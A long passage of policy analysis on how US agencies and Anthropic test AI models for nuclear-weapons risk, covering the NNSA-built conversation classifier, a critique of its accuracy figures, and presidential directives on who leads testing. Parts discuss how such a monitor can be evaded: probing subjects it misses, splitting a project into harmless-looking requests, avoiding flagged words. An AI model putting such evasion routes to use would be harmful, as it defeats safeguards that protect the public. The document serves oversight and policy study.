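A cleared employee could read the worst transcripts and tell her managers how worried to be, but she would have difficulty fixing the model. If she removed a leaked detail from the training data by deleting only the web pages that had it right, her record of deletions would show which pages were accurate, which is the kind of selection that DOE's no-comment policy forbids. If she trained a filter on the classified transcripts, the filter itself might be Restricted Data, at least if Zhang and Henderson are right that a model's weights can be. The company could not then run it on its commercial servers. She would have to use measures that her colleagues could have taken without her, such as restricting a whole subject. Her knowledge would help her choose the right subject, but her colleagues would have to trust her choice.

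NNSA could instead tell the company only whether a model had passed or failed. Nobody at the company would need a clearance, and managers would know whether to delay a release. But if the model failed, the engineers would not know what to fix. They could make it refuse all nuclear questions or guess at what to change.

A persistent company could also use these verdicts to identify the subject behind a failure, even if NNSA didn't intend to reveal it. Suppose the problem lies in one of ten nuclear subjects. The company submits a version that refuses questions on five of them. If that version passes, the problem is among those five, and if it fails, the problem is among the others. By halving the remaining subjects each time, the company needs at most four submissions, each requiring a round of classified testing.

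Giving the company a list of topics to block would be quicker, but a detailed list would reveal as much as a request to block particular answers. A coarse list would reveal little, since DOE's published regulation already identifies the subjects officials presume to be Restricted Data, and a developer could draft a list from that. But it would also block legitimate questions, and a careful spy could avoid the listed words anyway.

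The remaining option is for the company and NNSA to build a tool together from unclassified material. Specialists use their classified knowledge to decide what goes into the tool, but the tool contains none of that knowledge, so uncleared engineers can inspect and repair all of it. Anthropic and NNSA did this in 2025.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier

The work began with NNSA's unclassified list of nuclear risk indicators, which are warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The biscuit company with the secret recipe could similarly give its telephone operator a list of signs to help tell a rival's spy from a customer with an allergy, without revealing the recipe.

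Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which Anthropic compares to an email spam filter. To test it, they needed conversations with known labels. Real conversations belonged to customers, and the red team's transcripts had to stay in the classified environment, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. Anthropic made more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and a company spokesperson said it used made-up prompts to protect users' privacy.

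Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the partners repeated the cycle.

The check could in principle have leaked information, because an expert who insists that an innocent-looking prompt is harmful gives the company a hint. But the labels concerned only the subject of a conversation, so a correction would reveal much less than a specialist's grade on one of Claude's replies.

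When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already using it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If the classifier ran on a tenth of all conversations, it would catch only about a tenth of the concerning ones, however good it was at recognising them. Anthropic described the classifier as monitoring conversations and identifying misuse, and did not say that it blocked replies. Monitoring of this kind can lead to an investigation or a closed account, but the user may already have the answer.

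### What the test figures imply

The make-up of the test can be worked out from its results: 94.8 per cent detection, no false alarms and 96.2 per cent overall accuracy. Axios at first reported that the 5.2 per cent of errors were benign conversations labelled as harmful, then corrected its story, because they were harmful conversations labelled as benign. If h is the harmful share of the prompts, the misses make up 5.2 per cent of h. Since every error was a miss, they must also account for the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that the classifier got wrong:

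0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign test prompts, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. By the usual statistical convention, the result is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7 per cent. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but 81 prompts are too few to support that claim.

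Small error rates have large effects when concerning conversations are rare. Suppose the classifier examines a million conversations, ten of them concerning. It would catch nine or ten of those if it performed as well as in the test. The number of false alarms depends on what one assumes about the other 999,990.

| Illustrative assumption about benign conversations | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
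|---|---|---|
| The classifier never flags one, as in the test | 0 | All |
| It flags 3.7 per cent of them all | About 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| It flags 3.7 per cent of the 990 that concern nuclear subjects, and no others | About 37 | About 1 in 5 |

The second assumption is much too pessimistic. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, and a classifier that sometimes confuses reactor physics with weapon design is unlikely to flag a conversation about cooking. But the calculation shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The classifier would label 96.3 per cent of the million conversations correctly, almost the same as in the test, yet nearly all its alarms would be false. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

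The classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one benign conversation in 105,000 if at least half its alarms were to be genuine. Demonstrating a rate that low with artificial prompts would take more than 300,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. Real traffic easily supplies that many conversations, and staff can count the false alarms by reviewing only the flagged ones.

On the illustrative figures, the classifier would miss roughly one concerning conversation in every two million conversations, so it would take too much reading to find misses among the unflagged ones. In practice, developers can estimate the miss rate only with artificial prompts and red teaming.

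It would also help to know what the missed prompts had in common, but Anthropic did not describe them. If the classifier missed prompts roughly at random, a would-be weapon builder who sent two concerning prompts would get both past it only about once in 370 attempts. If the dozen or so misses were all on one subject, someone interested in that subject could keep asking about it without being flagged. A pattern among the misses might be sensitive, although the prompts were unclassified and NNSA's staff presumably saw which ones the classifier got wrong.

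The figures may also overstate how well the classifier performs. Anthropic said it wrote the artificial prompts to validate the system, but Axios reported that the company used them both to train and to test it. A classifier usually does better on examples it was trained on than on new ones. Even if Anthropic kept the training and test prompts separate, it revised the classifier over repeated rounds of feedback, so the final version may do better on the test prompts than on unfamiliar ones.

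### The classifier in real use

On real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms. Events in the Middle East, presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to a bomb may look suspicious on its own, but alongside other questions about the same airstrikes, it looks like interest in the news. The classifier therefore works as a first stage, and a fairly high false-alarm rate is tolerable if the next stage can clear most of the alarms with little effort.

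Reviewing conversations together has its own weaknesses. Someone seriously interested in weapons could ask questions during the same week, and a summary might group that person with the news readers. The method also starts from conversations the classifier has already flagged, so it does not help detect a person who splits a project into many requests that each look harmless.

Better evidence that the classifier catches real attempts came from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were routinely testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. It correctly flagged their queries. This blind test is more persuasive than a demonstration, but Anthropic did not say how many queries there were or whether the classifier missed any. Unlike a spy, the red teamers also had no reason to hide from the classifier, since they did not know about it.

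Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real user traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the artificial prompts. The company gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic, so the test percentages are the only published measurements.

### What is lost in translation

An unclassified list of suspicious questions can omit the finding that matters most. Suppose a biscuit company's secret is how long the dough rests before baking. The head baker gives the telephone operators a list that includes questions about oven temperatures and malt suppliers. A caller asks when the mixing shift ends and when the baking shift begins. The operators tell him, and he can then work out the resting time. The baker could have put shift times on the list, but then the operators, and anybody who got hold of the list, might have guessed that timing was important.

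NNSA would face the same choice if it found that Claude was unexpectedly good at some obscure step. An indicator that repeats common knowledge about weapons is safe to share, but a surprising one is more useful to the company and also reveals more. The list is therefore likely to be weakest where the red team learned something new. NNSA could hide the sensitive item inside a broad category or pad the list with decoys, but either would make the classifier flag more harmless conversations. Outsiders cannot know whether NNSA left out or disguised anything.

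Anthropic generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so a subject missing from both the examples and the indicators would probably have been missing from the test too, and the classifier could have scored 100 per cent without being tested on it. NNSA's staff could have noticed the gap when they reviewed the results, but pointing it out would have disclosed what the list was meant to conceal.

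Safety staff also apply rules less well when they do not know the reasons for them. An engineer who knew why an item was on the list could recognise the same danger in unfamiliar wording, or in a question about another industry that uses the same process. She could judge whether a borderline conversation deserved investigation, and whether one miss on one item was worse than ten on another. Without the reasons, she has to treat the items as roughly equal and follow their wording closely. She cannot tell when an item has become obsolete, for example because DOE has declassified the subject, or when a more capable model needs a new one. She depends on NNSA for updates. It has been unclear whether Anthropic still gets them since early 2026, when DOE began reviewing its contracts with the company.

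The classifier preserves the specialists' sense of which conversations look like weapons work, but not their judgement of whether Claude's answers were good. It may flag a student's garbled conversation about bombs as readily as one that contains a real secret. It also leaves the model unchanged, so it would not stop a thief who copied the weights and ran them elsewhere. It would be unlikely to flag a state's engineers asking for help with ordinary mathematics and software, since those conversations need not mention nuclear weapons.

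The Frontier Model Forum is more hopeful about translation. Its *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security argues that nuclear experts can tell AI developers about credible threats without revealing sensitive details. That is plausible for the civilian sites the Forum was discussing. An expert can warn that somebody might use a model to piece together a building's layout from public documents, and a developer can act on the warning without knowing any building's actual weaknesses. For weapon design, the information that would make a warning useful is more often secret.

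### Whether other developers adopted the method

An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier, and the company said it was making its resources available to other leading developers. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic added a condition, calling the partnership a blueprint that any developer could use "in partnership with NNSA". It also promised to share its "approach" with the Forum, but did not mention handing over the indicators or the finished classifier.

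A company that received the indicators could write its own prompts and train its own classifier with modest effort. One that received only a description of the method would have to persuade NNSA to supply indicators and check labels, and NNSA's specialists have other duties. NNSA might well cooperate with a large American company but would be unlikely to send its indicators to a Chinese one such as DeepSeek.

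As of October 2026, no other developer appears to have announced that it had adopted the classifier or built its own with NNSA. In January 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account of its work, but it did not report that any member had followed Anthropic's example. It wrote that there was substantial uncertainty about which further measures were needed and which industry was best placed to take them, and it listed shared tests that use no classified information as future work.

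This silence is only weak evidence that nobody adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum says it will publish material from its nuclear workstream only after expert review, because publications on this subject can spread dangerous information or attract the wrong kind of attention. The only news item on the workstream's page is Axios's report on the Anthropic classifier. A company might also keep its monitoring quiet so that people don't try to evade it. But some companies may have chosen not to adopt the method because they thought existing filters against weapons questions were enough, or doubted that nuclear knowledge was a serious enough risk to need a special tool.

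Developers that release open weights could make little use of the method. Zhang and Henderson point out that filtering is extremely difficult once anyone can download the model. A malicious user would not install a classifier published alongside the weights. Such a developer would have to change the model before release, for example by removing nuclear information from its training data. The Frontier Model Forum calls that approach promising but says its effectiveness is still an open research question. Uncleared staff would again have to decide what to remove without knowing which pages were accurate, so they would probably have to remove whole subjects.

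## US directives on who tests for nuclear risk

Anthropic needed NNSA's help to build its nuclear classifier, and any company copying the method would need the same help. Whether NNSA has to provide it depends on who in the government is responsible for testing AI models for nuclear risk. No statute appears to assign that responsibility. Presidents Biden and Trump have handled the assignment through directives, and since June 2026 no published directive has given the responsibility to anyone.

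### What a directive can do

A president instructs federal agencies mainly through executive orders, which the government publishes, and national security memoranda, which can have classified parts. The president can use either to assign work, set deadlines and choose which agency leads. The next president can cancel either kind of directive with a signature. Directives provide no money, so a busy agency can receive a new task without new staff.

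A president can impose duties on private companies only under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red teaming. Companies could comply without letting any official use their models. Government testing was voluntary under Biden's directives and remains voluntary under Trump's.

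Testing is legally voluntary, but companies can still face pressure to take part. A developer that sells to the government has an obvious reason to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not give the legal basis. Officials can evidently force a company to act in some circumstances, but this does not show that they could require one to submit a model for nuclear tests.

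### Biden's order and memorandum

In Order 14110, Biden told DOE to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce output that posed a threat in several fields, including nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. According to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, the order also directed NIST to work with DOE and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. NNSA began testing Claude six months after Biden signed the order. Wendin Smith of NNSA described the tests to Axios, speaking of models that "generate outputs" representing nuclear risks. Her wording closely followed the order's, which suggests that NNSA saw the pilot as part of carrying out the order.

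The order also called for a national security memorandum, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, became the most detailed public instruction on nuclear testing of AI. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Commerce, the main point of contact for developers and told Commerce to lead voluntary unclassified testing of models before release, on subjects including cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. That instruction excluded nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

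This division gave DOE the whole subject, including the unclassified part, which was more than secrecy required. Commerce could have tested models on general nuclear physics or dirty bombs with unclassified questions and left only weapon design to DOE. Biden did not explain the choice, but an agency that could see the classified answers was presumably better able to decide which questions were safe to ask openly.

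Biden told DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of nuclear and radiological risks, whereas he told the National Security Agency to develop one for cyber risks. The difference in wording may be accidental, or it may reflect how hard it is to put Restricted Data and a commercial model on the same computer. The nuclear capability was to include facilities for classified and unclassified tests that could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. DOE was also to build automated evaluations, update them regularly, and give human red teamers an interface for questioning models.

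Biden also asked for "technical and legal tooling" to move models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether they were government-owned, company-owned or open-weight. A company's weights are among its most valuable property, so it would want to settle who could copy them, how long NNSA could keep them and what would happen if they leaked. Negotiating those terms separately for each model could easily take longer than the test.

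The memorandum set its deadlines as numbers of days from signing, which give these dates:

| Deadline | Task for DOE |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the testing capability |
| 22 April 2025 | Use it to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model |
| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Send the President an assessment of the results |

All three dates fell after Biden left office. Anthropic's posts from March and August 2025 show that NNSA was still testing Claude during this period, but no public document appears to show whether DOE met the deadlines or sent the President an assessment.

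DOE had to finish the initial evaluations within 30 days of a model reaching NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days therefore began once somebody had installed the model on a suitable system, regardless of when the company released it or offered it to the government. NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet about a month after its public release, and a delay of that kind would not have counted toward the 30 days. If a company never sent its model, the deadline would not apply.

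In NSM-25, Biden called for testing models without significant modification and, where appropriate, with further training or other changes that might improve their performance. Whichever version of Claude NNSA had in the pilot, the policy was to test beyond the commercial version where that would be informative.

Each assessment for the President was to summarise the findings on every model tested in the previous year, comment on whether the testing methods were adequate, and recommend any corrective action, expressly including steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. This is probably the closest a public directive has come to addressing whether a model's answers can be Restricted Data. It does not settle the question, because the wording fits a model that reveals secrets to its users but would also cover a testing system that failed to protect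 data officials had put into it.

NSM-25 also made the AI Safety Institute the main channel for telling developers when any agency found that their model could significantly harm public safety. NNSA was to share its results with the Institute within 30 days of completing an evaluation, as far as classification allowed. A serious nuclear finding would thus pass from cleared specialists to the Institute, a Commerce Department office, before reaching the company, and detail could be lost at this extra step. NNSA and Anthropic nevertheless worked together directly on the classifier. This did not necessarily depart from the memorandum, because a list of warning signs is not a finding that a particular model is dangerous.

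Biden also told DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect declassification decisions, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted and anonymised data. Lackner and Kara report the same worry about civilian nuclear sites.

The Department of Energy (DOE) read the memorandum broadly. The next day, in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), it announced that NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole government. Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, called AI "a game-changing technology" and said the government was responsible for evaluating its effects.

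### Agreements between agencies

DOE and Commerce had already signed an agreement to work together on testing, but they did not announce it until 30 October 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the agreement allows the national laboratories to lend their equipment and specialists to the AI Safety Institute. Its main areas of work include methods of protecting private data and classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, which were also planned under NSM-25, but the announcement did not list nuclear weapons among them. Commerce needed a partner with classified facilities, but DOE led on nuclear risk and so did not need Commerce's help to judge a model's answers about warheads.

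The following month, the Institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists DOE and ten of its national laboratories among the first members, along with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear security, among other subjects, and its members were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together.

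On its face, a Commerce office was now chairing a group that dealt with nuclear risk, which the President had kept out of Commerce's testing a month earlier. The two arrangements are compatible if Commerce organises meetings and DOE does the nuclear work. NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25, so it evidently saw no conflict. But NIST did not say in the announcement who would decide if DOE and Commerce disagreed about a nuclear result, or whether the taskforce had ever examined one.

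### From January 2025 to May 2026

Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but left NSM-25 in place. DOE therefore kept its formal lead on nuclear risk for more than 16 months after the order that led to it was rescinded. NNSA also continued testing Claude, which is good evidence that the testing did not depend on Order 14110, though it may have depended on NSM-25.

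In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations. One was that CAISI, as the Institute had been renamed a month earlier, should lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that had expertise in nuclear, radiological and other weapons. This was a change of emphasis from NSM-25, which had made DOE the leader on nuclear risk. The plan did not repeal that presidential memorandum, however, and a month later Anthropic was still describing NNSA as its partner.

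NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none.

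The agreements provide for testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. In principle, a company could sign one agreement with CAISI and have NNSA test its model under it, without the separate partnership that Anthropic arranged. There is no public sign that this has happened. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the tests would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, roughly the list that NSM-25 had given Commerce. Nuclear risk may be missing because DOE still led on it, or because nobody had considered it.

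### The June 2026 directives

Trump signed two AI directives within four days. The first, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

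Order 14409 contains nothing about nuclear risk, and its section on testing does not name DOE, although other agencies can take part "as appropriate". A model can be "covered" only because of its skill in cyber operations, so one that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at weapon physics would fall outside the order. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so the government might receive the same models anyway, but it would have requested them for a different reason and given them to different specialists.

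Officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials could have added nuclear questions to it, but the order did not instruct them to.

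The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This removed DOE's published lead role on nuclear risk, the 30-day limit for evaluations and the yearly assessment for the President. The new public text does not transfer the nuclear test to another agency or contain the word "nuclear".

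The administration's reasons for the change had little to do with nuclear weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and accused it of burdening the government with "ideological mandates" and encouraging agencies to depend on single suppliers when buying AI. The nuclear provisions probably disappeared because they were part of a document the administration disliked for other reasons, but no official appears to have explained the omission.

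Most of NSPM-11's many instructions about testing concern AI that the government itself uses, and they do not replace instructions to test for nuclear risk. The Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence have to write standard methods for checking such systems, and officials have to plan secure computing facilities with a "test range" for national security uses. These tests check whether a system works reliably and obeys its operators, so a system could pass all of them and still reveal secret information about warheads to the public.

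The provision closest to the old nuclear task directs the Secretary of Energy and others to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Its stated purpose is to protect American AI, for instance from rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. NNSA could probably justify nuclear red teaming on these grounds, because theft of a model's weights would also remove its safeguards, but the provision does not require it.

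Another clause could affect whether the Claude tests continue. Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces rely on. The order applies to agencies that run national security systems, which presumably include DOE. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", though that phrase may refer only to trying out products before buying them. If Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counted against it, the Secretary of Energy might be able to use this exception to keep the company as a test partner, and would have to report it to the White House within 30 days.

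*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two former officials' views on how much had changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, argues that the Biden government sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing, while Trump has brought testing in-house and made it a condition of contracts. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change. Neither discusses testing for nuclear risk, and Nguyen's contrast does not fit it well, because that testing was already in-house under Biden, led by DOE. NSPM-11 removed the instruction to do it.

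### The classified annex

Trump promised a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026. It could contain provisions that the public text lacks, including a new assignment for NNSA. Biden's NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but he published its main nuclear provisions. The task was evidently not secret in 2024, and NNSA had already talked to reporters about its tests. Moving the assignment into a classified document would therefore change past practice, but it would be easy to defend because the list of models under test and the results might both be sensitive.

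As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report that the White House issued the annex. The lack of a report is poor evidence of whether it did, because the government would have no duty to announce a classified document and would not want to publicize a missed deadline.

Other official statements since June do not settle who leads nuclear testing. DOE's web page on AI still describes the department as leading nuclear and radiological testing for the government, but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether DOE reviewed that claim after Trump cancelled the memorandum it rested on. In its July account of the June directives, the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress that DOE would help secure data centres and advanced AI, but did not mention that DOE's nuclear testing role had lost its published basis. CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October, does not appear to have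 claimed or disclaimed the nuclear work.

The status of the agreements between agencies is also uncertain. DOE and Commerce signed theirs before NSM-25 existed, so the agreement seems unlikely to count as guidance "associated" with that memorandum. The taskforce is more vulnerable because NIST created it to carry out NSM-25. But as of May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and CAISI's new agreements depended on it for feedback, so the administration would probably have said so if it had meant to abolish the taskforce a month later.

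### The authority that does not depend on a directive

NNSA began testing Claude six months before NSM-25, so it did not need that directive to do so. Trump's NSPM-11 also includes a standard clause preserving any authority an agency holds by law. DOE's legal authority has two main sources.

The Atomic Energy Act makes DOE responsible for deciding what is Restricted Data and for protecting it. The injunction power behind the *Progressive* case and the subpoena power that Zhang and Henderson point to come from the Act, so a change of presidential directive would not remove them. Nobody seems to have tried such a subpoena on an AI company. If one worked, DOE could obtain information from a developer that refused to cooperate, which none of the presidential directives enables it to do.

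DOE's general mission is the other source. The 1999 law that created NNSA lists promoting non-proliferation and reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction among the agency's purposes, and DOE's *Nuclear Security* page still includes non-proliferation in the department's work. Testing whether a popular AI product could help someone build a bomb fits easily within that mission.

The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE a much stronger claim to run tests on weapon design than tests on dirty bombs. DOE controls most access to Restricted Data, so tests on warheads would tend to go to NNSA's laboratories whatever a president ordered. Information about radioactive sources in hospitals is mostly not Restricted Data, so CAISI or the Department of Homeland Security could test models on it without asking DOE. Without a directive naming a lead agency, two agencies might run the same test, or each might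 assume the other was running it.

A mission also allows the department to run the tests without requiring it to. With no deadline and no yearly assessment due at the White House, managers who are short of cleared specialists can postpone the tests, and people outside the department may not notice. Managers may well be tempted to postpone them, because projects backed by a presidential order, such as the Genesis Mission, need the same specialists.

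### Bills that would put testing in the DOE

Congress could remove this uncertainty by giving DOE the job in a statute, and senators have proposed two different ways to do it. The Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024 would have created a central AI programme in DOE with $2.4 billion a year for five years and required it to evaluate the risks of AI. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* entry, the bill is now defunct and applied mainly to the government, so it would apparently have given DOE little power over companies.

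The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2938) introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that companies could not deploy an advanced model commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* bill-tracking page.

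The programme would cover far more than nuclear weapons. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that one of the programme's purposes would be to collect data on the likelihood of harmful AI incidents generally. DOE would have 90 days after enactment to establish the programme, which looks optimistic. Biden gave NNSA 120 days just to seek to develop the nuclear part, and NNSA already had a pilot running.

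Compulsory testing would cover companies that never submit a model, but it could also reveal classified results. If DOE refused to approve a model that had passed every unclassified test, the developer's competitors and foreign governments could guess that it had failed a classified one. Officials could reduce this risk by announcing only that the model had failed the programme as a whole, but the developer would want to know why and might challenge the decision in court.

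The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals, a House bill (H.R. 6356) that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft covering security tests of frontier models. It does not describe either as a way to assign testing for nuclear risk.

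The next Congress may be more receptive. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that Democrats would take control of both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) covert chatbot tests, will chair the Senate committee on homeland security. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, she wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly and plans an early hearing on the risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The GAO tests involved conventional explosives and the electrical grid, so a law written in response to them might not change how models are tested for nuclear risk.

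## Why nuclear risk is tested in secret and biological risk mostly in the open

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security sent the White House a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it released its findings in June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). That spring, the Department of Energy (DOE) was working on another report, on AI and nuclear threats alone. According to FedScoop, that report was classified.

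Tests of AI models divide in much the same way. Companies, non-profit groups and even a nuclear weapons laboratory have published experiments on whether AI helps people do laboratory biology, while NNSA appears to have published none of its results. Unclassified tests are not always public, however. CAISI's tests for biological risk can involve uncleared staff, but none of the agreements it has announced seems to require it to publish the results.

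### Law and expertise

The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, but no American statute does the same for biological weapons. Under the ordinary classification system, a chatbot's answer to a private user about a virus is not secret. A company's biologists can therefore ask the question, grade the answer and email the transcript to an engineer. They still have to worry about the answer spreading, but not about whether sharing their own notes is illegal.

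This explains why companies can test for biological risk themselves, but not why the government tests it mostly in unclassified settings. Officials can classify their own biological work whenever they think national security requires it. Without a born-secret law for biology, the United States ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The government did not need such a law either to order classified tests of AI models' hacking skills in 2026.

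Where the experts work may matter more than secrecy law. Nearly everyone who knows whether a warhead design would work has worked for the government, while people who know whether a virus experiment would work are mostly in universities, hospitals and companies. Classifying tests for biological risk would exclude most of the people able to run them. But the two explanations are connected, because secrecy law is a large part of why warhead designers have had no other employer.

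One study suggests that secrecy depends more on the subject being tested than on who runs the test. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, published a test of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Half had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and half had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

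With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance, and staff had helped those who got stuck. The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers work. An earlier version of ChatGPT, with vision and voice, kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The same laboratory could not have published a comparable account of a model's mistakes about warheads.

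### Open publication and the treaty ban

Life scientists usually publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and they have defended this practice even for dangerous research. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Many of the people who now test AI for biological risk trained in this tradition.

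Physicists once had a tradition of open publication like the one in biology, but they gave it up in 1940 because they feared that Germany might build a bomb. Biologists have probably kept theirs partly because no comparable fear has led them to abandon it.

The treaty explanation applies particularly to governments. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Defensive work is lawful, so whether a project breaks the treaty can depend on its purpose. The treaty has no inspectors to check that purpose, so a secret project invites suspicion. Secret warhead work at Livermore does not raise the same question, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state.

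Secret government work has raised this suspicion before. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The staff had made only harmless microbes, but some arms control specialists thought such projects came too close to what the treaty bans. A classified test of an AI model could look worse to other countries, because government scientists would be asking for help with dangerous pathogens and keeping the answers secret.

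Biden's advisers evidently had this in mind. When the White House ordered a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks in NSM-25, it asked for safeguards so that nobody would see the tests as "offensive capability development". The memorandum has no such warning about nuclear tests. That passage does not mention the treaty, but the difference fits this explanation, since another treaty bans chemical weapons. The treaty explains the government's caution well but explains little about companies, which can test in the open or in private without anyone accusing them of running a state weapons programme.

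### Physical obstacles

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas the starting materials for biological weapons occur in nature and grow in ordinary laboratory equipment. They argue that skill is one of the main barriers for a novice in biology.

Based on the physical obstacles alone, there would seem to be more reason to keep the biological tests secret than the nuclear ones. A leaked nuclear detail does limited harm if a bomb-maker with perfect knowledge still lacks plutonium. Good advice might be the main thing a would-be bioterrorist lacks if nearly everything else can be bought.

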